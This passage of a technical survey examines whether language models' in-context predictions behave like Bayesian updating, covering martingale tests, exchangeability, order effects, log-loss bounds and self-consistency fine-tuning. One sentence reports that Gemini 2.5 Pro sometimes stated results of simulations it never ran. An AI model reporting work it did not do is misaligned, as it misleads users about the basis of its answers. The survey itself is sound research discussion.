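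In the third test, the model read records of patients with an unknown disease. Each record stated in words whether the patient had a fever and whether the diagnosis was positive. The researchers separated patients with a fever from those without, so that they could treat the diagnoses in each group like tosses of a coin with its own bias, and applied the same statistics they had used for coin tosses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the reference, although the simulated paths were only half as long as the list of real records. Both had also done comparatively badly on coin tosses, so it is hard to tell how much the change from digits to words contributed to the deviations.

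### Does uncertainty shrink as it should?

Falck and colleagues computed the third statistic only for a fair coin and short paths, where all the models they compared came close to satisfying the martingale property. They used two "fractional" reference models as well as the ordinary one. A fractional model counts each observation as only part of an observation, so it learns less from each toss than it could and is more uncertain than it needs to be, but its uncertainty still falls at the normal rate. The comparison therefore allows for language models that behave this way.

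The spread fell more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian models. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt contained few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3, which had also done best on the first two statistics, came closer to the reference. However, comparing the larger GPT-3's individual runs with the reference range showed a clearer deviation than their median had suggested.

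The choice of prior matters more for this statistic, since a forecaster with a strong prior is confident from the start. But no single prior seems to explain GPT-3.5's results. Its small spread after a few tosses would require a prior concentrated near the true bias, which would also keep the spread small after many tosses. But after many tosses, GPT-3.5's spread was larger than the reference model's.

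This matters to anyone who wants to measure a model's uncertainty by the spread of its simulations. With GPT-3.5, a user would be too confident when there was little data, which is when a measure of uncertainty is most useful.

### Small errors on long paths

Falck and colleagues did not expect any language model to satisfy the property exactly, because nothing in the design of a transformer enforces it. Even a design that ignores the order of the examples does not guarantee it, as *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out. They imagine a model that first works out what kind of text it is continuing and then predicts accordingly. If it departs from Bayesian prediction with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one departure over m steps is

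1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

For p = 0.01, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier over 100 steps, but only 22% over 25 steps. Over 1,000 steps, a departure is practically certain. A model could behave well at almost every step and still fail on long paths. This is why the researchers restricted their main tests to fairly short paths, and why failures on the shortest ones, such as GPT-4's on coin tosses, are more informative.

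The formula gives the chance that an error occurs, but not how much it affects the result. If errors were rare and equally likely to favor heads or tails, they would largely cancel out in an average over 200 paths. A steady drift toward 1 requires errors that lean in one direction, or a model that tends to persist in an error once it is in the context. Accumulated small errors can therefore explain why long paths are harder, but they don't by themselves explain the drift of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

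Passing the test on short paths is also less informative, because short paths recover only part of a forecaster's uncertainty. After 50 real tosses, paths of 25 simulated tosses recover about a third of the variance of Laplace's posterior, and paths of 100 recover about two thirds. The headache trial needs only 50 simulated patients, which falls between the two path lengths the researchers tested after 50 real tosses.

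The authors conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do rule out exact Bayesian prediction for the models that failed the test, but *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* replies that such failures may increase a model's log loss only slightly.

### Does instruction tuning make it worse?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst across the tests. They were also the only models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow users' requests. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models less Bayesian. They are most interested in the comparison between GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-3, which they describe as similar apart from the tuning. Earlier work found that instruction tuning also tends to worsen calibration.

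The evidence for this is thin. It rests on two models from one company, which did not publish all the differences between them and their predecessors. GPT-4 was also run through a different interface from the other models. In the test with normal draws, GPT-3.5 was the only model whose average and spread did not clearly drift. Gu and colleagues later compared OLMo3-7B-Think with its base model on choosing a random digit. Their results show that further training can badly distort a model's probabilities, but the comparison did not involve simulated trials. A better test would run the same simulations on one model before and after each stage of its training.

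Further training, or fine-tuning, can also bring a model closer to the martingale property. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 separately on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses with randomly chosen biases and on 5,000 sequences of patient records. The fine-tuned models still did not pass every check.

### A check of whether the model suits the task

A model can pass the martingale test and still be the wrong model for the data. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use predictive resampling to look for this second kind of problem. Their method takes over an older idea from Bayesian statistics, the posterior predictive check, which compares real data with data that the model itself generates:

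1. Put n worked examples of a task in the prompt and have the model simulate further examples, adding each one to the context.
2. With this longer list in the context, draw n new examples independently of one another.
3. Compute the model's average log loss per token on these new examples and on real examples that were not in the prompt.
4. Repeat the procedure, and record how often the loss on the model's own examples is at least as high as on the real ones. This share is the "generative predictive p-value".

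A low value means that the model assigns much lower probability to the real examples than to the ones it simulated. The simulated examples in step 1 take the place of a draw from the posterior, since each run converges on one possible explanation of the data.

Jesson and colleagues tried the check on Llama-2-7B with four tasks. The model was good at judging whether film reviews were positive and at sorting news by topic. It did little better than guessing at telling whether two medical questions meant the same thing or whether one sentence followed from another. The prompts contained 4 to 64 worked examples, and the researchers simulated 10 more in each of 20 repetitions.

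The check separated the two kinds of task better than chance at every threshold tested, from 0.01 to 0.5. The paper recommends a shorter version, which skips the simulation in step 1, when reducing computation matters most. The full version with a threshold of 0.05 was generally more accurate than the shorter one at any threshold. With 20 repetitions, the full version rejects the model at that threshold only if the real examples have the higher loss every time. In experiments with numerical data, prediction errors also tended to be larger when the full version gave a low value, so a low value can warn a user that the prompt contains too few examples.

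The forecaster that gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss passes every martingale test but can fail this check. Suppose the coin is fair and ten of 20 held-out tosses are heads. The forecaster's average loss on these tosses is 1.20, against an expected 0.33 on its own simulated tosses, so the p-value is practically zero. The check can also miss a bad forecaster. A forecaster that always gives heads 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on any toss, real or simulated, so its p-value is 1 even if the coin lands heads nine times out of ten.

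The method also depends on the property that Falck and colleagues test. Jesson and colleagues assume that the model is at least approximately exchangeable in order to prove that the check agrees with the ordinary Bayesian one as the simulation grows without limit. Simulating only 10 examples leaves little room for drift to build up, but good results on short runs of coin tosses may not carry over to film reviews.

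### Tests on later models

No one seems to have published a rerun of Falck and colleagues' tests on the language models of 2025 or 2026. The closest work is by Kim and colleagues, who had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B each answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the model's earlier answers in the context. Because every answer was a single letter, they could read the model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from sampled outcomes.

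When Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answered a question from a test of common sense, its average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then leveled off. In the 2024 tests, failures became more frequent as the paths grew longer. This difference may arise because Falck and colleagues started with at least 20 real outcomes in the prompt, while a model that answers a question repeatedly starts with none, so its first few answers are its only evidence about how the sequence goes.

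The measures also differ, and the 2024 statistic is poorly suited to finding an early shift in a long path. If a model's predictions were off by 0.2 for the first five of 100 simulated tosses and steady afterwards, the average predictions in the two halves of the path would differ by only 0.02.

Other recent studies use related ideas for different purposes. *Martingale Score* (2025) examines whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons. The initial belief should not predict the change if the model changes its belief only in response to new evidence. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) includes a martingale test for transformers trained specifically to choose among options with unknown payoffs, rather than for general language models.

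*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer general models, but on stated probabilities rather than simulated trials. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt gave the prior and the exact probability of each result for each protein, and the model had to state the posterior. All five models were far from the right answer after a few experiments when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The three that could reason came close to the exact posterior when they did so. In a harder version that has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it did well once it could execute code.

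A reasoning model in the headache trial might likewise calculate each patient's chances with a formula such as Laplace's rule. If it then sampled each simulated patient's outcome according to those chances, it would satisfy the martingale property. Sampling may be harder than calculating the chances, since models do poorly when prompted to pick random digits or servers.

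## Does a model learn from the counts alone or also from their order?

An exchangeable forecaster of coin tosses needs only the counts of heads and tails. The martingale test does not directly check whether a forecaster relies on these counts alone, since the forecaster who moves halfway toward each outcome passes it while giving recent tosses more weight. Researchers have therefore varied the evidence to test how strongly a model responds to the counts and whether its prediction changes when the same outcomes appear in a different order or form.

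### How strongly models respond to the counts

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, with and without instruction tuning. It compared the probabilities the models gave "heads" and "tails" after 50 wordings of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favored heads before seeing any tosses. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt helped little. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias. The tuned versions did somewhat better, mainly when the prompt described a coin that always or never lands heads.

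A forecaster can start with a skewed belief and still be exchangeable. For example, setting a = 7 and b = 3 in the formula (a + heads) / (a + b + tosses) gives an exchangeable forecaster that starts at 0.7. Evidence should correct such a forecaster quickly. After 25 heads in 100 tosses, it predicts 0.29, close to the observed frequency of 0.25.

The models also improved when the prompt listed tosses. Three tosses made a clear difference, but even after 100 the predictions did not fully match the coin's bias. Larger models in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, learned no better than smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most errors come from poor starting beliefs. This explanation works less well after 100 tosses, because a starting belief that carries the weight of ten tosses should hardly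 matter by then.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) followed seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters through 100 tosses of coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each toss arrived in a separate message. Each request for a prediction also included the running totals, so the models did not have to count. The models answered A or B. The researchers averaged each model's probabilities over both ways of assigning the letters to heads and tails, then compared the average with the probability given by Laplace's rule.

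The predictions for the three coins moved apart in the right directions, more clearly in larger models. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 1/2, and the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.745 for heads on the next toss, and no reasonable prior over the coin's bias would justify a prediction near 1.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. The models had to "predict the next flip" with a single letter, and the best guess for a coin that favors heads is heads every time. A model trained to give the best answer might put nearly all its probability on that letter without expecting heads on nearly every toss. Predictions more extreme than the observed frequency also don't prove that order matters. A forecaster who is sure that the coin's probability of heads is either 0.05 or 0.95 predicts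 exchangeably, and would give heads a probability of 0.95 after seeing 75 heads in 100 tosses.

How the tosses were divided into messages also affected the predictions. For the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the average distance from Laplace's rule was 0.26 with one toss per message, 0.15 with ten per message and 0.18 with all 100 in one message. The tosses, their order and the stated totals were the same each time.

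### A list of tosses and its totals

If only the counts matter, a list of 64 tosses and a sentence stating its totals should have the same effect on later predictions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this on nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They put either the list or the totals in the prompt, added 16 new tosses, and measured how much the old and new evidence each contributed to the prediction.

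Suppose that raising the share of heads in the old evidence by a small amount raises the prediction by a times that amount, and that the same change in the new evidence raises it by S times that amount. With m new tosses, the old evidence is worth

w = m × a / S

new tosses. For Laplace's rule with n old tosses, a is n / (n + m + 2) and S is m / (n + m + 2), so w is exactly n.

The models should therefore give the 64 old tosses the weight of 64 tosses. They gave them the weight of between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed the tosses, and between 9 and 151 when it stated the totals, depending on the model and the question. Some prompts asked for the chance of heads on the next toss and others for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, which should make no difference to a Bayesian forecaster. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. A model that treats 64 tosses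 as if they were 20 changes its forecast too much in response to new evidence.

Written reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a list or as totals. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, though Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

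These comparisons don't separate the effect of order from that of format, since a model could ignore the order within a list and still treat a sentence differently from a list. Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of position. When the 16 new tosses continued the old list on the same line, they had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss. For an exchangeable forecaster using Laplace's rule, S would be about 0.2.

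### Recent tosses and runs

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether models give recent tosses more weight. They built sequences of 100 tosses in which the first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the last 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. By the end, Laplace's rule would predict a probability of heads of about 1/2, but the models' predictions followed the recent tosses.

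To describe this, the researchers used a forecaster that discounts old evidence. It keeps a running count for heads and another for tails, and before each new toss is added, it multiplies both by a factor γ:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the toss is heads, + 0 if tails,

and likewise for tails. Its prediction is the heads count divided by the sum of the two. With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With γ below 1, the two counts together approach 1 / (1 − γ) and stay there, however many tosses the forecaster has seen.

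| Model | Best-fitting γ | Evidence retained, in tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Even a discount factor of 0.88 gives a toss from ten steps back only about a quarter of the weight of the latest one, though Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. They also write that instruction tuning generally lowers the factor. It did so for Llama and Gemma but raised the factor for Mistral.

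A forecaster with any such discount satisfies the martingale property exactly. With γ = 0.5 and starting counts of 1 each, this forecaster is the one that moves its prediction halfway toward each outcome. A model could therefore pass Falck and colleagues' first two checks perfectly and still base its predictions almost entirely on the last few tosses.

The evidence for discounting is limited, however, because the coin's bias changed halfway through and the prompts did not say it was fixed. The order of the tosses therefore carried information, and a sensible forecaster who thought the bias might change would also give recent tosses more weight. Li, Wu and colleagues used the same design on Llama-3.1-8B and two newer models. They measured the influence of the last 50 tosses minus that of the first 50, which would be zero for an exchangeable forecaster. The difference was 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B,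 1.02 for Qwen3-8B and 0.66 for Gemma-3-12B. Both experiments show that these models do not assume a fixed bias by default, but the prompts never ruled out a change, so we don't know what the models would do if they had.

When models generate random sequences, the dependence is often reversed, so that heads makes tails more likely on the next toss. People who commit the gambler's fallacy think tails is more likely after a run of heads, and sequences that people make up switch sides too often. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) found the same pattern in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose coin tosses had shorter runs and more switches than expected by chance. GPT-4 showed the pattern more weakly, and ChatGPT did not clearly show it. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) found strong negative correlations between neighboring tosses in sequences from GPT-4 and Gemma,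 but no consistent pattern in GPT-3.5.

All of these models are old, so their behavior may not carry over to current ones. Asking for random tosses also differs from asking for a prediction about a particular coin, because a model may imitate the sequences people write when they try to look random. Still, a head makes another head more likely in one setting and less likely in the other, so no single correction for order would work in both.

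### The order of examples in ordinary tasks

Researchers first worried about order in prompts that contain worked examples, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative. According to *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers found in 2021 that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In 2022, Yao Lu and colleagues showed that good orders came close to the best known results on some tasks, while bad ones did little better than guessing.

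*Order Matters* compared the effects of reordering examples and replacing them. The researchers drew ten sets of examples for each task and put each set in ten different orders. Across GPT-5 nano and models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the examples changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

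Testing many orders on a separate set of questions was enough to find a good one. But an order that worked well for one set of math problems was no better than a random order on another set, so the good orders probably don't put the examples in a generally helpful sequence.

Order also affects how models weigh evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equal amounts of evidence for and against a claim. The models kept more of their prior belief when the evidence supporting it came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model the same observations in different orders while it estimated an unknown function. The model's final predictions could differ with the order, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, ended in the same state every time.

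Accuracy can miss these effects because a change in order can shift a model's probabilities without changing its top answer. Researchers need to score the probabilities to find out how much the shift matters.

### The cost of order in log loss

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues provide such a measure in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised June 2026), the fullest reply to Falck and colleagues. They accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable, but argue that the effect of these failures can be measured in added log loss, which is often small.

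Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the correct probabilities are b and a forecaster predicts q, it is the extra log loss the forecaster should expect:

KL(b ‖ q) = Σ b(y) × log(b(y) / q(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. It is zero only if the two distributions agree, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero for something that can happen. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, equal to about 0.69 of the natural-log units used so far (nats). If the correct probability of heads is 0.75 and the forecaster predicts 0.60, the divergence is 0.072 bits. Swapping the two gives 0.078, so the direction matters.

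The reference b is an exact Bayesian forecaster. For coin tosses, its predicted probability of heads is (heads + 1/2) / (tosses + 1), which is like Laplace's rule but adds half a count for each outcome instead of one. If outcomes follow this forecaster's distribution, a model's expected excess loss over a whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at each step.

The reference makes the same prediction for every order of the earlier outcomes, but a language model may not. Let q_g be the model's prediction after reading them in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all the orders considered. Chlon and colleagues prove that

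average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J.

The first term on the right is the loss of the order-averaged predictor. The second, J, is the extra loss from using one order picked at random instead of averaging over orders.

Suppose the reference gives heads a probability of 0.6, and the model gives it 0.8 after one order and 0.6 after the other. The model's average excess loss is 0.0755 bits. The averaged prediction of 0.7 has an excess loss of 0.0326 bits, so J is the remaining 0.0429 bits. J is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It is zero when the model makes the same prediction after every order.

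Averaging a model's probabilities over several orders therefore does at least as well in log loss as picking one of those orders at random. The benefit varies widely between tasks. On 1,200 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, averaging 16 orders of the examples improved Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.002 nats. On multiple-choice math problems, averaging eight orders instead of using one improved it from 1.542 to 1.495. This removed some of the noise from order, but expected calibration error fell only from 0.320 to 0.310, and accuracy stayed near 43%.

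Sensitivity to order raised the models' loss more when they had to answer factual questions from several passages of evidence. Averaging over orders reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by 0.104 nats per token, about ten times the reduction for Llama-3.1-8B. The loss from ignoring exchangeability therefore isn't always small, and it can differ widely between models of similar size.

Averaging a model's predictions over all orders of the past trials makes each prediction depend only on the counts. A forecaster with this property passes a shuffling check but may still not be exchangeable.

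### The figures for Qwen2.5

The paper's main evidence comes from sequences with a known Bayesian answer. After 256 listed outcomes with two possible values, the excess loss on the next outcome was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. With four possible values, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

The researchers calculated these figures after mixing each model's prediction with a uniform distribution, weighted 99% to 1%. For two-valued outcomes, this keeps every probability at or above 0.005. The mixing can add at most 0.0145 bits to the excess loss, but it can remove far more, because it limits the penalty when a model gives almost no probability to something that happens. The figures therefore show that a slightly modified Qwen2.5 predicts well, as the authors acknowledge, but they don't put an upper limit on the loss of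 the unmodified model.

Predictions can also be noticeably wrong even when the loss is small. For binary outcomes, the 7-billion-parameter model's adjusted probabilities differed from the reference by about 0.04 on average and by 0.24 in the worst case.

The paper reports much lower divergences for order-averaged predictions after 256 outcomes, 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits for the two models. But it computes these in the opposite direction, with the model's distribution first, so the difference from the earlier figures does not measure the effect of order.

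The averaged predictions show that the models do not just copy observed frequencies. After four outcomes, both models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency, by more than 0.13 bits. The raw frequency gives zero probability to a side that has not yet come up, whereas the models gave it some. By 256 outcomes, the Bayesian forecast and the raw frequency nearly coincide, so a good match at that length is weak evidence that a model is Bayesian.

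Chlon and colleagues also looked for the counts in the models' internal activations. A linear readout recovered the number of ones and the sequence length almost perfectly in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This is partly because longer sequences tend to contain more ones. The readout recovered the share of ones less well, explaining 90% of its variation in Qwen and 78% in Llama.

They then replaced the part of Qwen's activations that appeared to carry the counts with the corresponding part from a different sequence. This moved the prediction 85% to 88% of the way to the prediction for that other sequence, while random replacements of the same size had almost no effect. Qwen therefore uses something like the counts, though its predictions also depend on order.

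### Position encoding as a cause

Position encoding gives a transformer information about where each token is in the text. To test its role, Chlon and colleagues changed the position numbers that Qwen2.5-7B received, without changing its weights or the text. In one condition, the numbering restarted with each example, so the numbers no longer indicated which example came first.

On the Bayesian prediction task, this cut the variance of predictions across orders about 21-fold, from 0.0051 to 0.00024 (a drop in standard deviation from about 0.07 to 0.016). But log loss rose from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. The model had trained with ordinary numbering, so the unfamiliar numbering probably made its predictions slightly worse.

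Starting each example at a random position number did not reduce the variance and raised the loss by 0.067. In a separate task where the first example was the most relevant, restarting the position numbers raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660. Position numbers are therefore an important way that order affects Qwen's predictions, but a model needs them whenever order matters.

The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses. Without position encoding, the variance across orderings was zero apart from rounding error. With any of four common encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that failures of exchangeability come from the encoding, not the architecture.

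The result without position encoding was certain in advance, because the way these networks pooled their inputs cannot depend on order unless the inputs include positions. Most language models process text from left to right, with each token drawing only on earlier ones. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that this design does not guarantee exchangeability.

The small networks with position encoding had information about each toss's position, as Qwen did, but their variance was at least 5,000 times smaller. This is probably because they trained only on tosses whose order carried no information, while Qwen learned from ordinary text, in which order usually matters. Position encoding makes order dependence possible, but its strength seems to depend mainly on training.

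Two other studies support this. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* shuffled 20 examples given to a transformer trained for Bayesian prediction, and the transformer's predictions hardly changed. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models on psychology experiments and then shuffled the earlier trials 50 times. Shuffling barely changed the predictions for a task in which people picked the odd one out of three objects, where trial order carries no information. It did change them for an experiment in which each trial depended on the previous response.

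### What a small loss leaves open

Chlon and colleagues have a good case if the goal is only to predict the next outcome. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, and a forecaster whose log loss is within a few hundredths of a bit of the Bayesian forecaster's is useful even if reordering the evidence would slightly change its forecasts. This dependence on order matters more if the probabilities are supposed to form one consistent set of beliefs.

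Predictions that depend on order can still obey the rules of probability, as the forecaster who expects alternation shows. They are inconsistent when the order is supposed to be irrelevant. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.45 after reading some tosses in one order and 0.55 after reading them in another, and a company is willing to bet at either price. An opponent can buy a bet that pays 1 on heads for 0.45 and sell it back for 0.55, gaining 0.10 whatever happens. Yet if the correct probability is 0.5, the excess log loss of either forecast is less than 0.01 bits.

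A small divergence provably limits how far predictions can vary with order, but the limit is loose. An average excess loss of 0.020 bits still allows a root-mean-square difference of 0.17 between the predictions after two random orders.

Excess log loss is an even poorer guide to epistemic uncertainty. After 256 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, the reference forecaster's remaining uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of about 0.031. A prediction that is off by this much adds only 0.003 bits to the loss. A model with an excess loss of 0.020 bits may therefore have errors larger than the uncertainty a researcher is trying to measure.

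Longer simulated sequences require a smaller excess loss per step because the losses add up. If the excess loss stayed at 0.020 bits per step, it would reach 1 bit over the 50 simulated patients in the headache trial. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the model and the reference differ by at most 0.59 in the probability they give to any event over those 50 patients. After about 145 steps, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. To keep the difference below 0.05 over 50 patients, the excess loss would have to be about 0.00014 bits per step, some 140 times smaller.

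These are upper limits, so the actual errors could be much smaller. The excess loss on each prediction may also shrink as the context grows, and Chlon and colleagues give conditions under which the total excess loss grows only as the square root of the context length. But their figures for Qwen2.5 include the 1% floor, which doesn't apply when a simulation samples from the model's own probabilities.

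Whether the errors cancel out matters as much as their size. Suppose a forecaster follows Laplace's rule but always adds 0.03 to the probability of heads. After 50 heads in 100 tosses it predicts 0.53, which raises its expected log loss by only 0.003 bits if the correct probability is 0.50. If it then simulates 1,000 tosses and reads each result, the extra heads enter its counts and raise later predictions. On average its prediction climbs to about 0.60. This drift of 0.07 exceeds the standard deviation of Laplace's posterior after the original 100 tosses, which is about 0.05. If each error were the same size but as likely to favor tails as heads, the expected log loss at the first step would rise by the same amount, but the prediction would not drift on average.

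## Can a model be made to predict more exchangeably?

Kim et al. (ICML 2026) tried to remove the drift they had found when a model repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question, first by changing the prompt and then by fine-tuning. Other researchers have trained small networks from scratch to predict exchangeably, but none of these is a general language model.

### One question, a hundred answers

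Kim and colleagues call their procedure prompted predictive resampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt contains the question and asks for a list of 100 answers, one letter per line. It instructs the model to decide how likely each option is, then draw each line independently from those probabilities, ignoring earlier lines. The program fills in the list by predictive resampling. Averaging each letter's share over many long runs gives a single forecast for the question, which is the mean of the martingale posterior.

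The average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then leveled off. Kim and colleagues compare this to the "burn-in" of a Markov chain simulation, the early draws that researchers discard because they still depend on the starting point. They suggest that the earlier answers act as a record of how unsure the model is, and that after a few answers this record is long enough to keep the predictions steady. They found a similar pattern when OLMo-3.1-32B wrote out full solutions to math and science problems, but there they could only compare averages of the model's internal representations of the solutions, a much cruder measure than exact probabilities.

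The martingale property requires more than a stable average, so they also measured drift after particular histories. For a given history of answers, they compared the model's prediction for the next answer with its average prediction several answers later. But they tested only one history of each length, drawn from the five most likely, so the model could still drift after less typical histories.

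When a question has more than two options, a model can satisfy the martingale property and ignore the order of past answers without being exchangeable. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a theorem by Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini that gives the exact conditions under which a prediction rule is exchangeable. The prediction must not depend on the order of past outcomes, and the next two outcomes must be equally likely in either order. The martingale property guarantees the second condition with two options, but not with three. Suppose a model picks its first answer at random from A, B and C. Its second answer is always B after A, C after B, and A after C, and it repeats that second answer forever. This model satisfies the martingale property, and its predictions can be computed from the counts of earlier answers alone. But it produces A then B a third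 of the time and never produces B then A.

### Seed answers and the self-consistency loss

To reduce the early drift, Kim and colleagues first collected several answers in separate calls, using the ordinary short prompt that requests a single letter. They put these "seed answers" at the start of the list in the longer prompt, and the model continued from there. With five seeds, most of the early drift disappeared.

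Seeding requires extra calls for every question, so they also tried to train the drift away. Let pₖ be the model's average prediction for the answer k places ahead, estimated from simulated runs. For an earlier place j and a later place k, their self-consistency loss is the cross-entropy

−Σ pₖ(a) × log pⱼ(a),

where the sum runs over the options a. Training treats the later prediction as fixed, so only the earlier one moves. If the model gives B a probability of 0.5 for the first answer and 0.7 on average for the sixth, training raises the first figure toward 0.7. The places ran only from one to six answers ahead, because the drift occurs early.

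The researchers added a small set of weights to Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned them on simulated answers to CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. This substantially reduced the drift on CommonsenseQA and on two tests not used in training, AI2-ARC (science questions) and TinyMMLU (mixed exam questions). Combining fine-tuning with seeds reduced the drift most.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a small enough loss makes the model approximately a martingale. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions at any two places is at most ε after every history, the probability of any event differs between those places by at most √(ε/2). When ε is 0.01 nats, this bound is about 0.07. The proof assumes that training has made the divergence this small for all places and histories, but training covered only six places and a limited set of histories.

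The loss does not involve the correct answer, so a model that always answers A has a loss of zero on every question. Its target is also the later predictions, which may be worse than the early ones. The forecaster in the previous section that always adds 0.03 to the probability of heads drifts further from the correct probability as it reads its own simulations. Training its early predictions to match its later ones would remove the drift by making the first prediction worse.

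### Accuracy and calibration

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for all the options, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gave each of the five CommonsenseQA options a probability of 0.2 would have a Brier score of 0.80 and a log loss of 1.61.

| Method | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error, AI2-ARC | Calibration error, TinyMMLU |
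|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 1.52 | 0.643 | 0.127 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| One seed | 74.0% | 0.91 | 0.384 | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Five seeds | 78.0% | 0.88 | 0.432 | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0% | 0.97 | 0.354 | 0.114 | 0.194 | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.79 | 0.330 | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |
| Asked directly | 78.0% | 3.04 | 0.345 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |

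Repeated answering without seeds greatly lowers accuracy. Five seeds restore it to the level of a direct question but not above it. The same happens on the other two tests. On AI2-ARC, accuracy is 62.6% without seeds, 80.7% with five seeds and 80.5% for a direct question. On TinyMMLU, the corresponding figures are 46.0%, 61.2% and 61.2%.

The clearest gain is in log loss. Llama's direct answers have a worse log loss than uniform guessing, even though 78% of them are correct. On a question it gets right, the model must give the correct option a probability of at least 0.2, so those questions can add at most 1.26 to the average. The rest of the loss comes from the 22% it gets wrong, and is so large that the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the correct option on those questions must have been below 1 in 3,000. Averaging over a long run of answers avoids these extreme losses by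 moving some probability to the other options. Flattening the direct probabilities might do the same with much less computation, but the comparison does not include it.

Calibration does not always improve as drift falls. On CommonsenseQA, seeding reduced drift, but calibration error rose from 0.127 without seeds to 0.197 with five. Fine-tuning then brought it down to 0.067. In the fine-tuned model, using five seeds instead of one cut the error by more than half on AI2-ARC but increased it on TinyMMLU. For OLMo-3-7B on TinyMMLU, calibration error was 0.094 without seeds or fine-tuning and 0.299 with both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the martingale property concerns a model's consistency with itself and cannot guarantee good calibration.

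The OLMo-3-7B results need some caution because they appear to include a copying error. On CommonsenseQA, the log loss and the Brier score are identical to four decimal places with no seeds and with five, although accuracy rises from 57.4% to 73.0%.

The evidence for fine-tuning also doesn't show how well a fine-tuned model forecasts from the question alone. Fine-tuning was meant to make the first answer a usable forecast, without seeds or long runs, but the accuracy and calibration results for the fine-tuned models all use at least one seed.

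### Does seeding leave the average forecast unchanged?

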